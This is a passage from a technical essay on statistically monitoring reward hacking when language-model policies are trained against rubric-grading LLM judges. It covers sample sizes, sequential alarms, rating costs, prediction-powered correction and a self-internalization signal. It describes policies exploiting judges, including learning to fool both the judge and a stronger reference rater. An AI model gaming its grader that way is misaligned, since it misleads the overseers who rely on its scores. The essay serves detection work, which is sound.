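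The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but figures in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggest it is reasonable. On three benchmarks with groups of related questions, accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. Given the average group sizes, those increases imply correlations of about 0.09, 0.28 and 0.54 within groups. Two of the benchmarks group questions about the same passage, and the other repeats each question in several languages. Rubric verdicts may be correlated to a different degree, especially when a model grades a whole rubric in one request, so a team should estimate the correlation from its own baseline ratings.

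For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, not individual responses, to estimate uncertainty. It cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Ignoring a design effect of 2.8 would make standard errors 40% too small.

These formulas give a rough estimate of the smallest rise Mahmoud and colleagues could detect with 300 prompts. Their rubrics averaged about 26 criteria, and the weak judge passed roughly 28% of them at the start of the medical run, which makes about 2,200 passes. If passes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, that is equivalent to about 970 independent passes. From a starting rejected-pass rate of about 37%, they would probably have noticed a rise of six points or more. Their exploitation rate is noisier because it counts only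 newly passed criteria. If one criterion in ten was newly passed at each checkpoint, the smallest detectable rise would be about eight points. The reported rises of 26 points in medicine and 12 in science are larger than that, but small changes between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be noise.

### Rating the same prompts again

Using the same prompts at each checkpoint can recover some of the lost precision, because the analyst then compares verdicts on prompts of equal difficulty. Detecting a rise in the over-credit share from 10% to 20% takes 196 verdicts per checkpoint if the samples are independent. If the verdicts are paired by prompt and criterion, it takes about 102 pairs when the correlation between checkpoints is 0.5, and about 159 when it is 0.2.

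Miller recommends this paired comparison but understates its benefit. In his worked example, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and pairing reduces the variance by one third, but his formula gives a reduction of one half.

Pairing doesn't remove the random variation between answers to the same prompt. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces it, but using the same number of ratings on new prompts usually helps more. In another of Miller's examples, with the slip corrected, answering 198 questions ten times each instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Answering 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to 4.1.

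The rejected-pass rate is awkward to pair because a criterion forms a pair only if the judge passed it at both checkpoints. This leaves out newly passed criteria, where exploitation is most likely to show. Over-credit is safer to pair because it counts every criterion at both checkpoints. Alternatively, the analyst can resample whole prompts with all their verdicts and recalculate both rejected-pass rates each time, although Arawjo advises against intervals based on resampling when there are fewer than 100 items.

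### Criteria written for a single prompt

Most rubric criteria belong to one prompt, so each checkpoint yields only one rating per criterion. Collecting 196 ratings of a criterion would require sampling at least 196 answers to the same prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria on 500 prompts, and rating each criterion 196 times at each of two checkpoints would take about five million ratings.

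Analysts therefore have to group criteria by type. They could group them by subject, such as dosage or communication, or by form, such as criteria with several parts or criteria that require a reason. Grouping by form may be more useful for finding judge errors, since the largest category of wrong passes in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs was criteria with several parts that were only partly met. The team should choose the grouping before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings afterwards will find one that seems to show a divergence.

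The number of ratings limits how many groups can be tested. If the judge passes about ten criteria per answer, 300 prompts provide 3,000 passes. Splitting these evenly among 20 groups leaves 150 per group, which is too few to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, even with a perfect rater and no correction for multiple tests. With four groups, there are 750 passes per group. Each group needs about 770 to allow for four tests, the 90% rater described above and a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts, so 300 prompts can support about four groups. Detecting smaller changes would take more prompts or fewer groups. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that combining human ratings with model ratings can reduce the number of human ratings needed.

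Very small groups aren't worth testing. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and even 30 passes with a 10% rejection rate would contain only about three rejections.

Grouping criteria can hide a serious problem in a few of them. Suppose a tenth of the passes in a group concern drug interactions. If their rejected-pass rate jumps from 10% to 60% while the rate for the rest stays at 10%, the group's rate rises only from 10% to 15%. The team needs 683 ratings to detect that rise, but would need only a few dozen if it looked at drug interactions alone. Critical criteria should have their own group even if it is small, and the team may have to write extra prompts to fill it.

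A group's rejection rate can also rise even if no kind of criterion has become easier to exploit. In this invented example, the reference rater rejects 5% of passes on criteria that ask for a fact and 25% on criteria that ask for an explanation, at both checkpoints.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on fact criteria | 80% | 50% |
| Passes on explanation criteria | 20% | 50% |
| Rejected-pass rate of the group | 9% | 15% |

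The policy now earns more of its passes on criteria that the judge grades badly, but the judge is no easier to fool than before. Recalculating the late rate with the early mix of criteria shows this, because the result is 9% again.

### Checking at every checkpoint

False alarms also accumulate over time. Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated their policies every 25 steps, or 18 times by step 450. Eighteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 60% of the time. If every test uses the same baseline, the chance of at least one is somewhat lower, but a baseline that is low by chance can cause repeated false alarms.

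Li tested a monitor that repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new rating. When nothing had changed, the monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

Medical trials limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data by using group-sequential limits, which fix the number of looks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each. With five equally spaced looks, Pocock's version requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at every look, compared with 1.96 for a single look. But the method assumes that every look adds data about the same treatment. A policy changes between checkpoints, so pooling all the ratings would dilute a divergence that began late.

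CUSUM charts suit this situation better. They keep a running total of how far each result exceeds the expected level and reset it to zero whenever it turns negative, so a long run of low results doesn't hide a later rise. A third option is a confidence sequence, an interval that the analyst updates after each rating. With, say, 95% probability, the interval contains the true value at every update, so the analyst can check it as often as they like.

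Li's method belongs with confidence sequences and works like a series of bets. Suppose the baseline rejected-pass rate is 10% and the team wants to detect a rise to 20%. The analyst starts with a stake of 1, doubles it for each rejected pass, and multiplies it by 8/9 for each accepted one. If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

$$0.1\times 2+0.9\times\tfrac{8}{9}=1,$$

so the bets make no profit on average. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the analyst checks. If the rate has risen to 20%, the stake tends to grow and takes about 70 ratings to get there.

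The table shows an invented run in which the true rate rises after the third checkpoint. At each checkpoint, the team rates 50 passes, one per answer, on new prompts. One column shows the stake without resets, and the other shows it reset to 1 whenever a loss takes it below 1, which makes it a CUSUM chart. Because resetting allows a new start at every checkpoint, the threshold for a run of 20 checkpoints has to be 20 times as high, 400 instead of 20, to keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%.

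| Checkpoint | Rejected out of 50 | Stake without resetting | Stake with resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0041 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 | 38 |
| 6 | 11 | 3.2 | 781 (alarm) |
| 7 | 10 | 29 (alarm) | |

Without resetting, the stake has to recover its early losses, so the alarm comes one checkpoint later despite the lower threshold. The delay would be longer if exploitation began after 15 checkpoints instead of three.

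The calculation assumes the baseline is exactly 10%. If it was really 15% all along, a false alarm becomes likely, because the stake grows on average whenever the true rate is above about 14.5%. A baseline estimate of 10% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way with 196 passes, and by about 2 with 1,000. It is therefore worth rating many more answers before training than at any later checkpoint.

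The guarantee also fails if earlier verdicts help predict later ones. The example therefore uses one pass per answer and new prompts each time, so it loses the benefit of paired comparisons.

Li compared how well the betting method and a calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a kind of CUSUM chart, detect a change in the judge itself. Both methods used the judge's scores on a fixed set of human-rated answers. In one test, a slightly more lenient version replaced the judge model partway through.

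| Method | False alarms, two datasets | Detected the lenient version, two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| Betting | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% |

The comparison favors betting for this kind of small, lasting change. Resetting may still be useful, since every change came a quarter of the way through the stream and the bets had little time to accumulate losses before it.

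A simpler rule is to wait for two high results in a row, as Lyu and colleagues did. With their 200 answers per evaluation and a true share that stays at 3.6%, a pattern would exceed their threshold, 5 points above its starting value, by chance in about 0.6% of evaluations, but twice in a row only about 0.02% of the time. The difference matters because 14 patterns and 30 evaluations give 420 opportunities for a false alarm. Waiting for the second evaluation delays detection by only 10 steps.

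### Small batches or large ones

A team that can collect an average of two ratings per training step could rate 50 passes every 25 steps or 200 every 100. The table shows the approximate average delay between a sudden rise and its detection, assuming the baseline rate is known to be 10% and exploitation can begin at any step. Each schedule limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over 500 steps.

| Schedule | Delay, rise to 20% | Delay, rise to 40% |
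|---|---|---|
| 50 passes every 25 steps, each batch tested alone | 122 steps | 13 steps |
| 50 passes every 25 steps, stake carried forward with resetting | 79 steps | 14 steps |
| 200 passes every 100 steps, each batch tested alone | 55 steps | 50 steps |

Small batches tested separately work poorly for the smaller rise because each contains too little evidence to pass the strict threshold. Carrying the evidence forward from one batch to the next recovers much of the loss. For the larger rise, even 50 ratings are plenty, and most of the delay is the wait for the next check. Some planted shortcuts spread from 20% to 60% of answers in fewer than 20 steps, so frequent small batches with a running total seem the safer default. Large batches are better for slow declines like the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run.

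Rating more often shortens the delay further if it also increases the total number of ratings. When Li made the judge stricter and re-scored a human-rated answer after every 5 new answers instead of every 20, the median delay fell from 830 to 430 answers on one dataset and from 640 to 202 on the other.

### More ratings or more training runs

All these calculations concern one policy from one training run, so they leave out variation between runs. If the reference score varies between runs with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, and rating $n$ prompts adds sampling variance $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}/n$ to each run's score, the variance of the average over $R$ runs is approximately

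$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}\right).$$

Only more runs can reduce the first term. Yang and colleagues ran just one condition twice, and its late reference scores were 26.2 and 23.1, which imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If that figure is right, detecting a 3-point benefit from a training method would take about nine runs with the method and nine without. But two runs are so few that the true standard deviation could plausibly be as low as 1 point or many times higher than 2.2. A study with more runs can calculate its intervals by resampling whole runs, as Lyu and colleagues did.

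A team deciding whether to stop a run can ignore variation between runs, because it only needs to know whether this particular policy is exploiting the judge. A claim that a judge is safe to train against has to account for that variation. If two independent runs show no exploitation, the probability of exploitation per run could still be as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. After ten runs without exploitation, this upper limit falls to 26%, and it takes 59 such runs to bring it below 5%.

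## What ratings cost and where to spend them

A model can rate thousands of verdicts at every checkpoint for a few dollars, while the same work would take an expert more than three weeks. So it makes sense to have a stronger model rate nearly everything and people rate a small sample to check how often the model is wrong. The minimum sample size depends on prices, how closely the model agrees with people, and how the team picks the verdicts that people rate.

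### The price of one checkpoint

Yang and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, their training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, their reference rater, cost $3 and $15. Their medical test set has 1,000 conversations with about 12 criteria each, and a single request grades a whole rubric. If each request contains 3,000 tokens and the rater writes 600, or 50 per criterion, grading the set would cost $0.81 with GPT-4o-mini and $18 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning before answering costs more because providers charge for it as output. At 2,000 tokens per answer, it would add $30 to the Claude Sonnet 4.6 bill.

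These prices explain why developers train with the cheap judge. Judging from the size of the training set, Yang and colleagues' science run used about 64 prompts per step, and so about 1,000 answers. At the same token counts, grading 600 steps would cost about $490 with GPT-4o-mini and $10,800 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using Sonnet only to grade a checkpoint every 20 steps would add about $540, roughly doubling the grading bill. The true increase is probably smaller, because training rubrics are longer than the test rubrics.

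Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt covers the whole rubric in one call, although they call their three-model panel expensive and write that it takes three calls per criterion and prompt. Their rubrics average about 26 criteria, so 300 prompts produce about 7,800 verdicts per model. At 3,500 input and 1,300 output tokens per answer, a model priced like Claude Sonnet 4.6 would grade all 300 answers for $9, and three such models would cost $27. Grading each criterion in a separate call would repeat the instructions and the answer 26 times, raising the cost for three models to about $220. There is little reason to pay for separate grading, since it barely changed agreement with experts.

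If each verdict takes a minute, one expert would need 130 hours for the same 7,800 verdicts. Grading 18 checkpoints would take 2,340 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A minute is optimistic for criteria that require the rater to look something up. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses an illustrative price of $5 per human judgment, or $50,000 for 10,000 answers. If one judgment meant grading a 26-criterion rubric in 26 minutes, the rater would earn less than $12 an hour. That is too little for a physician, so the table assumes $100 an hour.

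| Rated at one checkpoint | Rater | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, 12 criteria each | GPT-4o-mini | $0.81 |
| 1,000 answers, 12 criteria each | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $18 |
| 300 answers, 26 criteria each | Three models at Claude Sonnet 4.6's price | $27 |
| 300 answers, 26 criteria each | One expert, 130 hours | $13,000 |
| 80 answers, 5 criteria each | One expert, 12 hours | $1,200 |

The last row grades only part of each rubric, which uses expert time better. Reading an answer takes time however many criteria the expert then grades, but further verdicts on one answer add less and less information because they are correlated. If reading takes $c_r$ minutes, each verdict $c_v$ minutes, and verdicts on one answer have a correlation of $\rho$, the best number of criteria per answer is

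$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_v}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If reading an answer takes five minutes, each verdict takes 48 seconds, and verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, rating five criteria per answer takes the least time. Collecting as much information as 196 independent verdicts then takes about 11 hours, compared with about 19 hours when rating either one criterion per answer or all 26.

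### Correcting the model with human ratings

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that, on its own, a small human sample gives a noisy estimate and a large set of model ratings gives a biased one. A two-stage estimate combines both kinds of rating.

Let $f$ be the training judge's verdict on a criterion, $g$ the stronger model's and $Y$ a person's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The team wants to know the average of $Y-f$, which is the judge–reference gap with its sign reversed. It can split this difference into two parts:

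$$Y-f=(g-f)+(Y-g).$$

The stronger model rates $N$ verdicts, which gives the average difference between the judge and the model. People rate $n$ verdicts that the model has also rated, which gives the average difference between the model and people. If the model's pass rate is 20 points below the judge's, and people's pass rate is 3 points below the model's, the estimated difference between the judge and people is 23 points.

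If the two samples are separate, the variance of this estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g-f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-g)}{n}.$$

For pass-or-fail verdicts, each variance in the numerator is the share of verdicts on which the two raters disagree, minus the square of their average difference. If two raters disagree on 12% of verdicts, equally often in each direction, the variance is 0.12.

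If the variance is 0.24 for $g-f$ and 0.12 for $Y-g$, then with $N$ = 7,000 and $n$ = 400 the standard error is 1.8 points. Without the stronger model, the team would compare human ratings directly with the judge's. If $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)$ is 0.24, 400 human ratings would give a standard error of 2.4 points, and it would take about 720 to reach 1.8. At the prices above, $8 of model ratings replaces about $530 of human ratings.

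Correlated verdicts make both estimates less precise. If people rate five criteria per answer, the model rates all 26, and the correlation is 0.2, the standard errors become 2.7 and 3.3 points.

In the first calculation, human ratings account for 90% of the remaining variance. Rating more answers with the model would therefore barely reduce the variance, but using a model that agreed with people more often would reduce it a lot.

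The gain disappears if the stronger model's ratings are no closer to human ratings than the judge's are. Suppose $\operatorname{Var}(Y-g)$ is also 0.24. The second term then equals the whole variance of the human-only estimate, and the first term adds to it. The standard error rises to 2.5 points, so the team would have paid for 7,000 ratings and got a slightly less precise estimate.

The real situation may be similar. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with experts, the panel's members scored about 80% and GPT-4o-mini about 75%. If those scores mean the graders disagreed with experts on roughly 20% and 25% of criteria, the two-stage estimate would save only about a fifth of the human ratings.

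### Prediction-powered inference

The two-stage estimate is an example of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the predictions contribute, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes. Applied here, the estimate becomes

$$\overline{(Y-f)}_n+\lambda\left[\overline{(g-f)}_N-\overline{(g-f)}_n\right],$$

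where the bars are averages over the human-rated or the model-rated verdicts. With $\lambda=0$ the team ignores the stronger model, and with $\lambda=1$ it gets the plain two-stage estimate.

The best weight depends on how well the model's disagreements with the judge predict people's disagreements with the judge. In the first example the best weight is 0.75, which lowers the standard error from 1.8 to 1.7 points. In the second example, the model's ratings are no closer to people's than the judge's are, and the best weight is 0.5. This gives a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 from human ratings alone. The model still helps because it makes different mistakes from the judge. If it made exactly the same mistakes, $g-f$ would always be zero and no weight would help.

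Prediction-powered inference needs human ratings of the current answers, whereas the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend needs the stronger model's sensitivity and specificity. Because the policy may learn to fool the stronger model, people have to rate some new answers each time, or at least at every checkpoint where a false result would have serious consequences.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller. This limit may not apply when a much stronger model rates a small policy, but a company training its most capable model has no stronger model to use.

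Halving the number of human ratings is hard even when the limit doesn't apply. With the best weight on the model's ratings and plenty of them, estimating people's pass rate takes $1-r^2$ times as many human ratings as it would without the model, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and people's. If half the criteria pass and the model wrongly passes as many criteria as it wrongly fails, 80% agreement gives a correlation of 0.6 and saves 36% of the human ratings. Saving half takes a correlation of 0.71, or about 85% agreement. Inconsistent raters may never agree with any model that often.

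### Dividing the budget

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often to use an expensive rater alongside a cheap one. In the notation used here, if a model verdict costs $c_g$ and a human verdict $c_Y$, people should rate the following share of the verdicts that the model rates:

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-g)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)-\mathbb{E}[(Y-g)^2]}}.$$

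The share of items that people should rate rises as the model's squared error approaches the variance of the difference being estimated. Once the error is nearly as large as that variance, the model's cheap ratings are no longer worth buying, and people should rate everything.

At the prices above, an expert's verdict costs about 1,400 times as much as a model's. With a squared error of 0.12 and a variance of 0.24, people should rate about 2.7% of what the model rates. A team that can afford 400 human verdicts should therefore collect about 15,000 from the model. Mahmoud and colleagues' 300 prompts provide only half that many, so in practice the team should have the model rate everything and spend the rest of the budget on human verdicts.

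The best share of answers to send to the expensive rater changes when that rater is another model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) used GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5, about 16 times as expensive, as the reference. GPT-5 labeled 50 of 1,000 answers (5%), and about 90% of the uncertainty came from that sample. The best share would have been about 17%. The 5% design still ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 alone, so it may have been good enough for ranking.

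That work also gives the rule that, at the best split, the expensive ratings' share of the variance equals their share of the budget. If they cause 90% of the variance but take up half the budget, the team should buy more of them.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* favors a larger reference sample when several policies share it, because the cost is spread across them. Sharing human ratings across checkpoints also spreads the cost, but it assumes that human ratings and the LLM judge's scores differ by the same amount at every checkpoint, and reward hacking can change that difference.

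Both calculations average over all verdicts, but the best rater may depend on the kind of criterion. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) studies how to choose among several judges with known prices but unknown variances, since a small specialized judge can be more reliable than an expensive general one in some domains. Some criteria don't need a judge. For example, a short program can check whether an answer contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

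### Choosing what people rate

A random sample represents the whole evaluation set, but most of its ratings go to verdicts that nobody would dispute. If people rate only the verdicts on which the judge and the stronger model disagree, they find more errors per hour, but the team gets the wrong total number of errors unless it corrects for how it chose those verdicts.

Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of verdicts, and people would find that the judge wrongly gave a pass in 60% of those and 5% of the rest. The true over-credit share is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%, or 16%. The table shows what a team would find on average with 400 human ratings, depending on how it chose which verdicts to have rated.

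| Choice of verdicts | Disputed | Undisputed | Plain average | Reweighted average | Standard error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 80 | about 320 | 16% | 16% | 1.8 points |
| Same proportions, fixed in advance | 80 | 320 | 16% | 16% | 1.5 points |
| Half from each group | 200 | 200 | 32.5% | 16% | 1.4 points |
| Mostly disputed | 380 | 20 | 57% | 16% | 3.9 points |
| Only disputed | 400 | 0 | 60% | impossible | |

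Reweighting multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of all verdicts. When every verdict has its own chance of selection, the team divides each human correction by that chance, so a verdict with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this method:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(g_i-f_i)+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-g_i)\right].$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the chance that a person rates verdict $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if someone does and 0 if not. Every verdict must have some chance of selection, because no weighting can correct for a group that nobody rates. Very small chances are also risky. In the row with 20 undisputed verdicts, each one counts for 5% of its group, which is 80% of all verdicts, so a single wrong pass moves the reweighted average by 4 points.

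A team that rates only disputed verdicts might assume that the judge is right about the rest. It would then report an over-credit share of 12%, close to the true share of 16%. But if the policy learns to fool both models, and the error rate among undisputed verdicts rises from 5% to 15%, the true share rises to 24% while the team still reports 12%.

Choosing which answers to rate by their reward has a similar problem. High-scoring answers are a good place to look for exploits, since training reinforces them most. But an answer can also score highest in its group because the judge happened to overrate it. If 16 answers are equally good and an unbiased judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best score will be about 0.18 too high on average. Human ratings of the top answers would show a gap of that size from the judge's scores even if the policy had learned no exploits.

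Sampling by criterion type guarantees enough ratings for rare but important criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, criteria that ask for a specific assertion carry 49.4% of the weight, while those that require checking for factual errors carry 3.6%. If the number of criteria follows the weights, 400 randomly chosen verdicts would include about 14 on factual errors. The team can rate more of these, provided it reweights the types before reporting an overall figure.

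Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such designs improve on simple random sampling in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They hid the labels in existing sets of human judgments and revealed only those that each design selected. One design sorted answers into ten groups by automatic score and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. On three sets of human preferences, this reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%. Using the scores again to correct the result added little, because the grouping had already used most of the information in them. Even the best possible linear correction within the groups reduced the remaining error by only 1% to 5%.

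Taking more ratings from groups that looked uncertain had mixed results across 19 question-answering systems, ranging from a 49.5% reduction in squared error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scorer showed almost no uncertainty about its highest-scoring group, so the design cut that group's human ratings from 25 to 5, but people rejected 23% of the answers in that group. A monitor could easily take too few ratings in the same way, because a judge may well give a confident pass to an answer that exploits it.

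Making the automatic scorer's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20. A team that wants to rate more disputed verdicts should therefore depart only moderately from proportional sampling. It should also keep the number of groups small. With 100 ratings on one dataset, the design had 40 groups, 30 with only two ratings each, and halving the number gave better results.

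Using early human ratings to decide where to collect later ones can also make confidence intervals too narrow. When Liu, Zou and colleagues pooled the early and late ratings in the question-answering tests, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A monitor with intervals that narrow would raise too many false alarms. It is probably safest to measure the trend with a proportional sample and keep a separate list of suspicious answers that people read but leave out of the estimate.

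### A signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside rater. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions, ask it to satisfy the criteria without mentioning them, and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

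$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{300\times 10}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j})-\ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{i,j})\right].$$

Here $o_{i,j}$ is the $j$th answer to prompt $i$, and the two $\ell$ terms are its average log-probability per token, without and with the rubric. If these averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write if it could read the criteria.

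In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than such high correlations would usually be, because both quantities rise quickly at first and then level off. In the weak-judge medical run, the square root of the step number, which contains no information about the policy, has a correlation of 0.91 with the panel's scores taken every 50 steps.

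The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In all four runs, the self-internalization gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, both the gap and the panel score peaked partway through training. Across three policy sizes in medicine, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel score, while choosing it by the weak judge's score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

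The gap could also shrink because the answers written with the rubric got worse. To check this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade such answers from the two weak-judge runs. The answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science throughout, far above the policy's ordinary answers. Answer length doesn't explain the pattern either, since answers lengthened most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

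At the prices estimated above, skipping the panel saves only about $27 per checkpoint, and the team still has to generate 3,000 answers. The measure is more useful to a team that can't send its answers to an outside company, or for deciding when to buy human ratings.

This signal can't show which criteria the judge wrongly passed, or in which answers. It also tracks the policy's overall progress, not the amount of exploitation, so it would miss the rise in the 32-billion-parameter policy's exploitation rate, which happened while the policy kept improving on the panel's score.

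The self-internalization gap also can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because the comparison answers are written to meet the same criteria. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, but the panel mostly preferred the untrained policy's answers when it rated without the rubric.
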